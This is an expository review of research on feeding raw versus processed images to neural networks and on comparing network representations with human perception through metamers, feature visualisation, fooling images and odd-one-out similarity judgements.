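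Hansen and colleagues trained more MobileNets on partly processed images to find out which steps helped. Black-level subtraction and tone mapping together raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average. The researchers credit tone mapping, since subtracting the black level only shifts every value by the same amount. White balance and the remaining steps added smaller gains. Denoising raised accuracy by 0.27 points on raw images and 0.09 on processed ones, which is within normal variation, and some networks did worse with it. Denoising may blur fine detail that a network could have used.

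The Bayer pattern itself caused few problems. Hansen and colleagues supplied it as one plane, as three colour planes with zeros for the missing values, and as four smaller planes, and found almost no difference. The first filters in their networks move two pixels at a time, so each weight always receives the same colour. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet, the first filters move one pixel at a time, so a weight receives red in one position and green in the next. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that losing two thirds of the colour values removes visible detail. These two differences probably explain much of why demosaicing mattered in Buckler and colleagues' experiments.

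### A brightness curve that loses nothing

Raw values crowd together at the dark end of the scale, with a few very large ones for lamps and bright sky. Hansen and colleagues suspected that this uneven spread made raw images hard to learn from. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with

f(x) = xⁿ

where x is a pixel value between 0 and 1. With n = 10, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.35 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.001. Taking the nth root restores the original, so the recoding is lossless apart from rounding. They trained a ResNet-18 five times for each of a series of exponents, always using the same exponent in training and testing. Accuracy at n = 10 was 3.70 points lower on average than with unaltered images.

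The drop must therefore come from how easily the network learns. Milder curves seem harmless, since Huang and Huang's fixed gamma curves hardly changed ResNet-18's accuracy on the same images. The values in simulated raw images are spread much more unevenly than even those in the n = 10 images, so a brightness curve could plausibly help with them. Gamma encoding was designed for the eye, but networks seem to benefit from a similar curve because it spreads the values more evenly.

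Hansen and colleagues also tested their networks on 4,000 real raw photographs of 50 objects. They report that the full pipeline raised accuracy by 5.0 points on average. But the top-1 accuracies they list for the four MobileNets average 6.4 percent with raw images and 9.2 percent with processed ones, a gain of only 2.8 points. One of the four did slightly better on raw images. Accuracy on these photographs was so low that the test provides little evidence about the size of the benefit.

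Processing also made a network less dependent on one camera. Hansen and colleagues trained a MobileNet on simulated raw images from one sensor and tested it on raw images from another. Its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 31.7 percent. When the images were processed by a pipeline adjusted to each sensor, accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

### Real raw images

Ljungbergh, Johnander and colleagues (2023), in *Raw or Cooked?*, avoided simulation by using PASCALRAW, a collection of 4,259 daylight street photographs with the original 12-bit readings. They trained an object detector to find pedestrians, cars and bicycles. One version received the raw mosaic, and another received pictures that a standard pipeline had made from the same readings. They also tried simple front ends that trained together with the detector. The best of these applies one curve to every reading:

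f(x) = ((x + 1)^λ − 1) / λ

Training adjusts only λ, which starts at 0.35. At that setting, a reading of 100 out of 4,095, or 2.4 percent of the maximum, becomes 23 percent of the maximum output. The table gives average precision over three training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Input | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Processed RGB picture | 50.5 ± 0.5 |
| Raw mosaic | 31.3 ± 1.2 |
| Raw, with demosaicing and a learned gamma curve | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
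| Raw mosaic, with the curve above | 52.6 ± 0.4 |

The curve raised the score on the raw mosaic by 21 points. It is reversible and has one parameter, so it cannot add information or detect objects itself. This is strong evidence that the scaling of raw values, more than their content, made them hard to use. The best version also used no demosaicing.

The advantage of 2.1 points over processed pictures is harder to interpret. Ljungbergh and colleagues suggest that the raw version does better in dark areas, and show three photographs in which it detects objects that the other version misses. Raw readings do have finer steps in dark areas than an eight-bit picture. But the table doesn't include a learned curve applied to processed pictures, so tuning the curve may account for part of the gain.

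Cui and colleagues used the same collection and found little difference between raw and processed images. Their detectors started with weights trained on ImageNet. One built on ResNet-50 scored 89.2 percent on demosaiced images with linear values and 89.5 percent on the logarithm of those values. *UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.6 percent for the camera's own processing. These scores use a more lenient measure, which accepts a box that overlaps the correct one by half. On a measure with the same threshold, Ljungbergh and colleagues' detector scored 84.8 percent with processed pictures and 64.7 percent with the raw mosaic. Plain raw data therefore scored about 20 points lower than processed pictures in Ljungbergh and colleagues' study, but less than one point lower in Cui and colleagues'.

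Demosaicing is unlikely to explain this, since Ljungbergh and colleagues' best detector did not need it. Pre-training may explain some of it. Cui and colleagues show that detectors for raw images do much worse on this collection when trained from scratch, probably because a few thousand photographs are too few for a network to learn good filters. Ljungbergh and colleagues do not say which weights they started from. However, pre-training on ordinary photographs should also favour processed images, so it could either widen or narrow the gap. The detectors also differed, and nobody has changed these conditions one at a time.

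Data augmentation is another reason to be careful when comparing the studies. Hansen and colleagues left out random cropping and flipping because these can disturb the Bayer pattern, so neither version of their images had the usual variety in training. Cui and colleagues demosaiced their images first and could use both. They also tested random changes of brightness and colour, added noise and blur, all applied to the raw data. The table shows a detector that trained on raw photographs taken in normal conditions, with scores in percent:

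| Test images | Standard augmentation | With added raw augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| Artificially darkened | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Artificially out of focus | 38.0 | 63.4 |

The choice of augmentation changed scores on altered images far more than the choice between raw and processed images changed scores in normal light. The effect of switching cameras also varied. When Cui and colleagues converted the test photographs to resemble those from two phones, this detector lost at most half a point. Hansen and colleagues measured a much larger loss for raw images, although they used different networks, sensors and tasks.

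### Photographs taken in the dark

The choice of processing matters more when there is little light. Cui and colleagues trained detectors on 1,800 raw photographs from LOD, a collection taken in real low light, and tested them on another 430. Li, Cheng and colleagues added their own pipeline to the comparison. The columns give the scores of two detectors in percent.

| Input | RetinaNet | Sparse R-CNN |
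|---|---|---|
| Camera's own processing | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Demosaiced raw image | 58.5 | 57.7 |
| SID, which brightens night photographs | 49.1 | 43.1 |
| RAW-Adapter | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| UniISP, trained for people only | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| UniISP, trained for people and detection | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| The same, with extra raw features | 63.9 | 62.3 |

SID is a network that turns dark raw images into bright, natural-looking photographs. Its output lowered the two scores by 9 and 15 points compared with raw images. A picture that shows people a night scene more clearly can therefore be worse for a detector.

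RAW-Adapter and UniISP are pipelines trained together with the detector. RAW-Adapter sets the brightness, smoothing, white balance and colours of each image, and sends information from the intermediate images directly to later layers of the detector. The last version of UniISP has a similar bypass. Both systems give the detector additional trainable parts, so their gains over raw images do not come from a better input coding alone.

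UniISP is meant to serve drivers as well as the car's software, for example. Li, Cheng and colleagues first trained its pipeline to turn raw images from a phone into pictures like those from a better camera. They then trained it together with the detector on

total loss = λ × human loss + (1 − λ) × machine loss

The human loss measures the difference from a reference picture, and the machine loss is the detector's error. The program sets λ to the recent machine loss divided by the sum of the two recent losses. If the human loss is 3 and the machine loss is 1, λ is 0.25 and both weighted losses are 0.75. This keeps either aim from dominating just because its loss is a larger number.

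Adding the detector's error to the training raised the two scores by 6.6 and 9.4 points, even without the bypass. Some of this gain may come from adapting the pipeline to a new camera, since the version trained for people had learned from the phone's images. Li, Cheng and colleagues used that version's output as the reference picture for joint training. They judged the results from example images and did not ask viewers to rate them. They also did not train the same pipeline for detection alone, so it is unknown how much detection accuracy is lost by keeping pictures natural. Their figures for raw images match those of Cui and colleagues exactly, so the two papers should not count as independent measurements of how raw images perform.

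### Brightness scaling for radio galaxies

Astronomers face an extreme version of the brightness problem. A radio galaxy can have a bright core and lobes that are a thousand times fainter. If a screen shows these values in proportion, the lobes are black. A common remedy is the inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

The function asinh(x) is close to x for small x and grows like a logarithm for large x. For a core of brightness 1,000 and a lobe of brightness 1, the outputs are 7.60 and 0.88, so the lobe appears at about 12 percent of the core's brightness instead of 0.1 percent.

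Lochner and Rudnick (2024), in *Astronomaly Protege*, used asinh scaling for the images shown to people but not for those given to their network. The program searches a telescope survey for unusual galaxies. Its network, pre-trained on ImageNet, learns to describe each image without labels, by giving similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image. An astronomer then scores a small number of images from 1 to 5 for scientific interest, and the program predicts the scores of the rest. The astronomer sees asinh-scaled images that include each source's surroundings. The network receives linear values after *sigma clipping*, which here removes both neighbouring sources and everything fainter than three times the noise level.

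Lochner and Rudnick compared the options on 1,031 images, 86 of which had a human score of 4 or 5. They ran each version 50 times and counted how many of the 86 were among the program's top 100.

| Scaling for the network | Sigma clipping | High-interest images in top 100, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 42.9 ± 5.3 |
| Linear | No | 38.2 ± 6.4 |
| Asinh | No | 36.1 ± 8.0 |
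| Asinh | Yes | 31.0 ± 8.3 |

With 50 runs each, the gap of almost seven images between the best linear and the best asinh version is too large to be chance variation in training. All the runs used the same 1,031 images, though, and Lochner and Rudnick doubt that linear scaling would be better in general. Linear scaling also had a clear drawback, since nearly all the high-interest galaxies that Protege missed had faint structure around a bright core, which is almost invisible in the linear images.

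In explaining their choice, Lochner and Rudnick write that machine learning often does better with a scaling that is not the best for people. They cite a master's thesis, Etsebeth (2022), *Anomaly Detection With Machine Learning In Astronomical Images*, which they date to 2020. The program in the thesis searches for unusual galaxies in visible-light images by fitting ellipses to contours of equal brightness. It then uses an algorithm called isolation forest to look for galaxies whose ellipses are easy to separate from the rest. A scaling that helps a program fit ellipses may not help a neural network, so the thesis is weak support for a general rule about networks.

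*Optimization of Deep Learning Models for Radio Galaxy Classification* (Denzel, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found that a scaling made for people can help a neural network. The study tested combinations of preprocessing methods on an object detector, using 11,836 labelled images of radio galaxies in six classes. Performance improved substantially with *z-scaling*, which astronomers developed for displaying images. This method selects a range of values around the image's median and spreads that range over the whole scale. Other stretches, including square-root and logarithmic ones, had no measurable effect. Sigma clipping helped in some cases.

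The two studies may favour different scalings because their tasks differ. The six classes depend on how many separate patches and bright peaks a galaxy has, and a patch counts if it is at least four times as strong as the noise. Z-scaling increases contrast at the faint end, where a detector has to tell whether two patches are connected. Protege's network had no labels to indicate which contrasts mattered.

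Lochner and Rudnick suggest giving a network several differently scaled versions of each image as separate channels, in place of red, green and blue. One channel can then preserve the differences between bright values while another shows the faint ones. Denzel and colleagues report that combining different transformations in this way was particularly effective.

### Display windows in medical scans

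Computed tomography (CT) involves the same choice. A scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where air is −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone is above 1,000. A radiologist views only part of this scale at a time, called a window. A typical window for soft tissue runs from −160 to 240, and values below it appear black while values above it appear white.

The window stretches the contrast inside its limits and discards the differences outside them. Two tissues 20 units apart differ by 5 percent of this window, but by only half a percent of a full 12-bit scale. Lung tissue and air both fall below the window, so both appear black. A network given the full range gets all the differences but has to learn from very small ones, as with linear raw photographs. Several windows in separate channels would preserve more of the range while keeping the useful contrasts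 large.

Mammograms also come in two versions. The standard for medical image files distinguishes images "for processing", which stay close to the detector's readings, from images "for presentation", which the manufacturer's software has adjusted for radiologists. A fair comparison would train a separate network on each version of the same examinations. It would also train one on the "for processing" images with a learned brightness curve, since a network could do poorly without the curve only because of how the pixel values are scaled.

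## Images that look alike to a network, shown to people

Different images can produce the same activations in a layer of a classifier. Some of this information loss is necessary, since a classifier has to give the same label to a dog in sunlight and a dog in shade. Researchers test whether a layer discards the same differences that people ignore by constructing a new image with the same activations as a photograph and asking people what it shows.

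### Inverting a layer

The method is called *inversion*. Let x₀ be a photograph and f(x) the list of activations that an image x produces at one layer of a frozen network. A program fills x with random noise and then uses gradient descent on the pixels to

choose x to minimise ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖²

The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Palacio and colleagues trained one decoder for all photographs, whereas inversion builds each image separately and uses no labels.

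In an inverted image, the features the layer responds to come from the photograph, and the rest comes from the starting noise. Suppose a layer has one unit, which averages two neighbouring pixels. The photograph's pixels are 0.8 and 0.2, so the activation is 0.5. The noise starts at 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.45. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so the program raises both equally, to 0.45 and 0.55. The activation now matches exactly, but the result has the noise's contrast of 0.1 instead of the photograph's 0.6, because the unit does not respond to contrast.

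The photograph is itself a perfect solution to the inversion problem, since its activations are the ones the program has to match. If inversion produces static instead, the layer gives nearly the same numbers for both images, and the program happened to find the static first. That result doesn't show that the photograph "looks like static" to the network.

### Model metamers

Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they look the same but have different spectra. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the word to inversion. A *model metamer* is a synthesised image that gives nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural image. The researchers had people name the object in each metamer, which is an easier test than the classical one of whether two stimuli look identical. People can tell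 two pictures apart by details unrelated to the object, which a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve.

Sixteen people viewed metamers made by inverting layers of VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but those from the final stages of all three networks were unrecognisable. Early-layer metamers from Inception-V3 and ResNet-101 also had a visible grid, plausibly because some filters in these networks move more than one pixel at a time.

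The larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 in each of 16 everyday categories. Generating each metamer took 24,000 steps. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than chance on three measures. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training images. These checks matter because a failed inversion would also look like noise.

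Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. Each person saw each of the 400 pictures only once, either as the original photograph or as a metamer from one layer, so they could not reuse an answer from another version. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named 89 percent of the natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

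For five standard networks, participants' recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the end. Their wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently mistaking late metamers of bears for dogs, for example. Feather and colleagues then tested five networks trained on larger datasets, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and recognition declined in the same way.

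### What helps, and what does not

Feather and colleagues changed the training, the architecture and the inversion itself to see which changes made metamers easier to recognise.

| Change | Human recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Better at some middle stages, near chance at the last |
| Training on images with misleading textures | No improvement |
| Robust training | Much better at late stages, but below natural photographs |
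| Training with random alterations of the same size | No comparable improvement |
| Smoothing before each reduction in resolution | Much better at middle stages, little change at the last |
| Penalty for roughness during inversion | Better, but less so than with robust training |

Robust training had the largest effect on late stages. All five robust networks in the main comparison produced more recognisable metamers than their ordinary counterparts. The alterations to the training images have to mislead the network, since random alterations of equal size did not have this effect.

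Robust training does not guarantee this result. It teaches a network to ignore changes that people do not notice, whereas a late metamer looks entirely different to people but leaves the network's activations the same. A network could resist every small perturbation and still give a photograph of a bear and an image of static the same activations.

A network's degree of robustness was also a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks, robustness and the recognisability of the final-stage metamers had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between networks with and without robust training. In a separate set of 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that smoothed its maps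 before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and added noise during training.

Robust networks rely less on high frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found, so their metamers might be easier to recognise only because they are smoother. To test this, the researchers inverted an ordinary AlexNet with an added penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels (last row of the table). People recognised these smoother metamers more often than the unpenalised ones, but less often than those of a robust AlexNet, so smoothness explains at most part of the robust networks' advantage. In MIT News' *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, Feather says of robust training that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

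A network can produce recognisable metamers without being a good model of vision. One that copied its input unchanged would pass the test perfectly but recognise nothing. In the 2019 experiments, metamers from an untrained audio network remained recognisable at stages where those from trained networks did not. Unrecognisable metamers are more informative, because they show that the layer has lost something people rely on, or has kept it in a form that the inversion did not restore. Having people choose among 16 icons also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, since people can beat chance even on badly distorted images.

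### Metamers shown to other networks

Like people, networks can fail to recognise late metamers made from other networks. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the others and recorded the labels they assigned. The other networks generally could not recognise late metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but they did better on those from robust networks. In the 2019 study, networks mostly failed to recognise late metamers even from a network with the same architecture trained from different starting weights.

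Across 219 combinations of network and stage, how well people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Much of what makes a metamer from a late stage unrecognisable to people is therefore peculiar to the network that produced it, rather than a general difference between networks and people. Robust training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, since other networks recognise the metamers of robustly trained networks better.

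Perhaps each person has similar private blind spots, and static made to match one person's brain would mean nothing to anyone else. Inversion can't test this in people, because it needs the system's parameters and responses. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't make such blind spots inevitable, because changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks. That is a good reason to expect better networks, but it doesn't show whether people have these blind spots. The *MAME* method instead starts with people, using viewers' feedback to explore metamers in several dimensions.

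If people fail to recognise metamers because of quirks in individual networks, an image matched to several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between networks every ten steps of the inversion. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth. At 80 percent, metamers from a single VGG-19 or a single vision transformer were unrecognisable, as in earlier results. Metamers from a group of four convolutional networks were recognisable, and those from a group of robust convolutional networks were clear and natural-looking.

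Transformers behaved differently. Metamers from a group of four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Metamers from robust transformers looked natural but also scored low for recognition. However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, not people, relying on the correlation that Feather and colleagues had found. That correlation came mostly from images made with one network at a time, and it may not hold for images made with several together.

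Lukas and colleagues suggest that results improve because a group of networks keeps what the task requires and averages out what is peculiar to each member. Their experiment does not exclude a simpler explanation. Each added network places more conditions on the same 150,528 pixel values, so fewer images satisfy them all, and those that remain may have to be closer to the photograph whether or not the conditions concern the object. Matching the same number of activations from one wide network and from several narrow ones would help to separate the two explanations.

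### How the regulariser changes the verdict

Many published inversions look much better than these metamers, even for ordinary networks. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the disagreement to the quantity that the program minimises:

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖ + λ R(x)

The first term is the mismatch in activations. R is a *regulariser*, a score for some other property of the image, and λ sets its weight. Feather and colleagues left R out of their main experiments. Researchers who want readable pictures often choose an R that penalises rough images, or they shift, scale or rotate the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. Nanda and colleagues added a regulariser that favours images that look unlike the photograph.

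The researchers first surveyed people about images made without a regulariser, which they call *identically represented inputs*. They made these images by inverting the second-to-last layer of each network for 100 photographs, starting from noise. In each survey, three online workers saw each image and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. The workers chose the photograph for 93 to 99.5 percent of the images from robustly trained ImageNet networks, but for at most 5.3 percent of those from ordinary networks.

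For robust networks, these percentages are far higher than one might expect from the results of Feather and colleagues. The task is easier, since an image needs only a faint likeness to the photograph to be chosen over noise. In a harder version, the workers matched each image to one of three similar photographs. They were right 97 percent of the time for a robust ResNet-50, compared with 33 percent for guessing, so those images must have kept a good deal of detail.

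Robust training did not always work. On CIFAR-10, people chose the photograph for 96 percent of the images from a robust ResNet-18 but only 39 percent of those from a robust VGG-16, although the two networks were about equally accurate and robust. The difference between architectures disappeared for networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

To compare the regularisers, Nanda and colleagues replaced the workers with LPIPS, a program that uses another network's activations to estimate how different two pictures look to people. The table gives the percentage of images that were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise, as measured by LPIPS.

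| Network | No regulariser | Favouring readable images | Favouring unlike images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary, ImageNet | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, robust, ImageNet | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| VGG-16, robust, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, robust, CIFAR-10 | 63 | 79 | 0 |

The robust VGG-16 shows the problem most clearly. Its images seem to have nothing in common with the photographs when there is no regulariser, but seem moderately faithful with the readable kind of regulariser. The network is the same in both cases, and many images give it nearly the same activations. The regulariser influences which of these images the program finds.

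The numbers need some caution because the robust ResNet-50 scored in the low fifties with LPIPS but 99.5 percent with people, and different versions of LPIPS disagreed widely. The last column is also partly circular, because it was scored with LPIPS after the regulariser had lowered the likeness that LPIPS measures. Nanda and colleagues show examples that look nothing like the photograph, but they did not survey people about them.

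A regulariser can also make the match less accurate. Feather and colleagues found that metamers made with a smoothness penalty tended to match the activations less well. With a strong penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers passed their checks at the first layer they tested in AlexNet. Nanda and colleagues found that the readable kind of regulariser failed when the target was random noise, because it removes fine detail and noise contains little else. Both groups recommend using no regulariser when comparing networks with each other, because some of the resemblance to natural images would come from the experimenter's choice of regulariser.

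### The starting image

The averaging unit described earlier suggests that the starting image should matter, because everything the layer ignores carries over from it unchanged. Nanda and colleagues report that the starting image made little difference to their scores. But the comparison they give is between two kinds of random noise, one with less variation than the other, and it uses the regulariser that drives nearly every score towards zero. Even there, the robust ResNet-50 scored 14 percent from one kind of noise and 3.5 percent from the other. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that either kind of noise is about as good a starting image as the other for ranking most networks.

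Feather and colleagues describe a related kind of adversarial image, in which a program starts with a picture from one category and changes it slightly until the activations it produces match those of a picture from another. To people, the result still looks like the first picture. For example, if the target is a dog, an inversion of a late layer that starts from noise may end as static, while one that starts from a cat and may change it only a little ends as a cat. These pictures show differences from the dog that the layer does not register, rather than what the network "sees" when it receives the dog.

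### Feature visualisation

Inversion matches all the activations in a layer, whereas *feature visualisation* looks for an image that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly. The part can be a single unit, a whole channel (all the units that apply the same filter at different positions) or the score for a label. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applies this method to the channels of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Its well-known images start as noise and develop fur, eyes and wheels.

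On its own, the method produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues think pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time are an important cause, because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Before each step, they randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. This removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

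The other improvement was a change of coding. The program no longer adjusts red, green and blue values directly. It adjusts the strengths of waves across the whole image, scaled according to how strong each frequency usually is in photographs, and converts the result to ordinary pixels before the network receives it. If z is the list of adjustable numbers and the matrix B turns them into an image, then

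x = Bz

A step of plain gradient ascent on z, with learning rate η, changes the image by

η B Bᵀ ∇a

where ∇a is the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. When B is a rotation, B Bᵀ is the identity, and the step is exactly the one the program would have taken in pixels. Under plain gradient ascent, then, writing the image as waves changes nothing by itself, for the same reason that a rotation of the input makes no difference to a fully connected network.

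The scaling makes low-frequency waves grow faster than high-frequency ones. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave with 10 cycles across the image gets about ten times the scale of one with 100. This factor enters once through B and again through Bᵀ, so for equal gradients the 10-cycle wave grows about a hundred times as fast. Broad shapes therefore appear early, and fine patterns build up only if the gradient favors them over many steps. Olah and colleagues used Adam, which evens out step sizes across the adjustable numbers, so the ratio in their pictures was probably closer to ten.

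Olah and colleagues treated colour the same way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the team measured these correlations in the training images and chose three new, uncorrelated colour numbers. Steps in this coding favour colour changes that are common in photographs, such as a change in overall brightness, over rare ones, such as more red with less green.

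The resulting pictures look quite different from those made in pixels, and Olah and colleagues judge them much better. Both methods use the same network, parameters, unit and set of possible images, so the same image would excite the unit most in each. They differ only in the route the search takes toward that image.

Olah and colleagues are unsure why this has such an effect. The new coding may only speed up the search, so that pixels would reach the same picture after enough steps. They found that the search keeps improving when they allow exponentially more steps, so it had not finished, which supports this explanation. Or the coding may lead to a different local optimum, an image that no small change can improve. The coding reduces fine patterns even when every other measure is switched off, which supports this second explanation. Either way, a visualisation looks natural partly because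 the researchers built statistics of photographs into the coding, so its natural look is poor evidence that the network prefers natural-looking images.

A single visualisation can also mislead about what a unit responds to. One GoogLeNet unit produced a picture that seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one curved upwards. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it supported this conclusion, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

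### Do the pictures help people predict the network?

Geirhos and colleagues (2023) tested the reliability of feature visualisations in *Don't trust your eyes*. They gave a network extra circuits that respond differently to synthesised and natural images. The visualisations then showed whatever pattern the researchers had chosen, while the network's behaviour on photographs hardly changed. So a visualisation can misrepresent a network that someone has tampered with. In ordinary networks, visualisations and natural images activated largely different units as they passed through the network. A synthetic image may therefore excite a unit by a route that photographs seldom use.

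In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can predict a unit's response after studying example images. They showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, although they were trained on more images or had more parameters. Participants predicted better from natural photographs than from feature visualisations.

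People given only the visualisations still did better than chance. But a researcher who wants to know what a unit responds to can do at least as well by looking through the photographs that activate it most, without having to choose a coding, regulariser or starting image.

### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) gives the most direct evidence that people can make sense of strange machine images. The study used 48 "fooling images", patterns that another group had made to get confident labels from a classifier and had described as unrecognisable. Participants had to guess the classifier's label for each image. In the first experiment, they chose between that label and one taken at random from the other images, and picked the classifier's label about 74 percent of the time. Agreement was above chance for 94 percent of the images.

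How often people agree with the machine depends heavily on the number of labels they can choose from. When participants chose among all 48 labels, they agreed with the machine only about 10 percent of the time, though this is well above the 2 percent expected from guessing. With two labels, a hint such as a curved outline or a yellow stripe is often enough to rule one out, even if the picture would never have brought the other to mind.

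Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysing these data and running five new experiments. They found much weaker and more variable agreement between people and networks, which depended on the images and the alternatives offered. For images made by some well-known methods, people did not agree with the networks at all.

The two papers and the metamer results are compatible. Many of the fooling images contain regular shapes and strong colours that hint at an object, while metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks mostly look like static. People can use such hints when they have few alternatives to choose from. Zhou and Firestone's result is good evidence that some fooling images are meaningful to people, but weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

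### Enhancing photographs for human learners

If robust networks produce images that make more sense to people, their gradients might also help improve photographs. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) used a robust network to change photographs slightly in the direction that raises its score for the correct label. The patches of Salman and colleagues had the same aim, but here the viewers were people, who named the objects more accurately in the enhanced pictures. The network's scores also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find difficult.

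The researchers then used both abilities to teach novices to tell apart unfamiliar categories, such as similar species of moth, types of skin lesion and kinds of tissue under the microscope. One group trained on photographs that the network had selected by difficulty and enhanced, with less enhancement as training went on. A control group trained on ordinary photographs. On new, unaltered test photographs, the first group's accuracy was 33 to 72 percent higher than the control group's, and its training took 20 to 23 percent less time.

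Testing people on unaltered photographs is important because an enhanced picture contains a hint chosen with knowledge of the answer. Better accuracy on enhanced pictures alone could mean that people had learned to read the hint. The test photographs had no such hint, so what the learners picked up must also occur in ordinary photographs. The overall gain reflects both enhancement and the selection of images by difficulty, so it does not measure the benefit of enhancement alone.

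## Network representations compared with human judgements

Experiments with synthesised images test whether people recognise what a layer preserves. Another method compares which ordinary photographs people and networks treat as similar. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a network's internal similarities between images match human similarity judgements. It concerns the representation itself, whereas most experiments on input codings measure only accuracy.

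### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers, using THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People tend to agree on some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but disagree on others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart's team used 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets to estimate that no method can match more than about 67.2 percent of the choices, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

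A network makes no such choice by itself, so Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, calculated one from its activations. They passed the three photographs through the network, took the activations x at a late layer, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ᵀx₂ / (‖x₁‖ ‖x₂‖)

The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining photograph is the network's odd one out. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for green texture and one for signs of an animal, with these activations:

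| Photograph | Green texture | Signs of an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 4 | 2 |
| Fern | 5 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 |

The similarity is 0.89 for the lizard and the fern, 0.65 for the lizard and the dog, and 0.24 for the fern and the dog. The dog is therefore the odd one out, although most people would probably choose the fern. If the experimenter halves the green-texture value for every photograph, the similarity falls to 0.71 for the lizard and the fern and rises to 0.79 for the lizard and the dog, so the fern becomes the odd one out. Halving is reversible, so the layer contains the same information either way. The task measures both which kinds of information a layer has and how much weight it gives to each.

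### Which training choices raise agreement with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this test to a wide range of trained networks. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted agreement with people (the correlation was 0.10), and the number of parameters made no difference. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot.

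The training objective mattered more. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in how much they agreed with people. SimCLR, MoCo-v2, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg all train networks without labels by matching the representations of altered copies of one photograph, but only SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also push the representations of different photographs apart. Networks trained with these two methods agreed with people more than networks trained with the other three, although the other three were more accurate on ImageNet.

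The training images mattered too. After a linear adjustment, the networks that agreed best with people were those trained on captioned images and one trained on JFT-3B, a very large private collection. For this adjustment, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each list of activations by a matrix W, which they fitted to human choices, and modelled the chance that people would pair images a and b as

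p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

Here i, j and k are the three images, and S_ab is the inner product of Wx_a and Wx_b. On objects left out of the fitting, the best networks matched 60 to 61.5 percent of choices. Results varied little across the captioned collections, which ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap to 67 percent.

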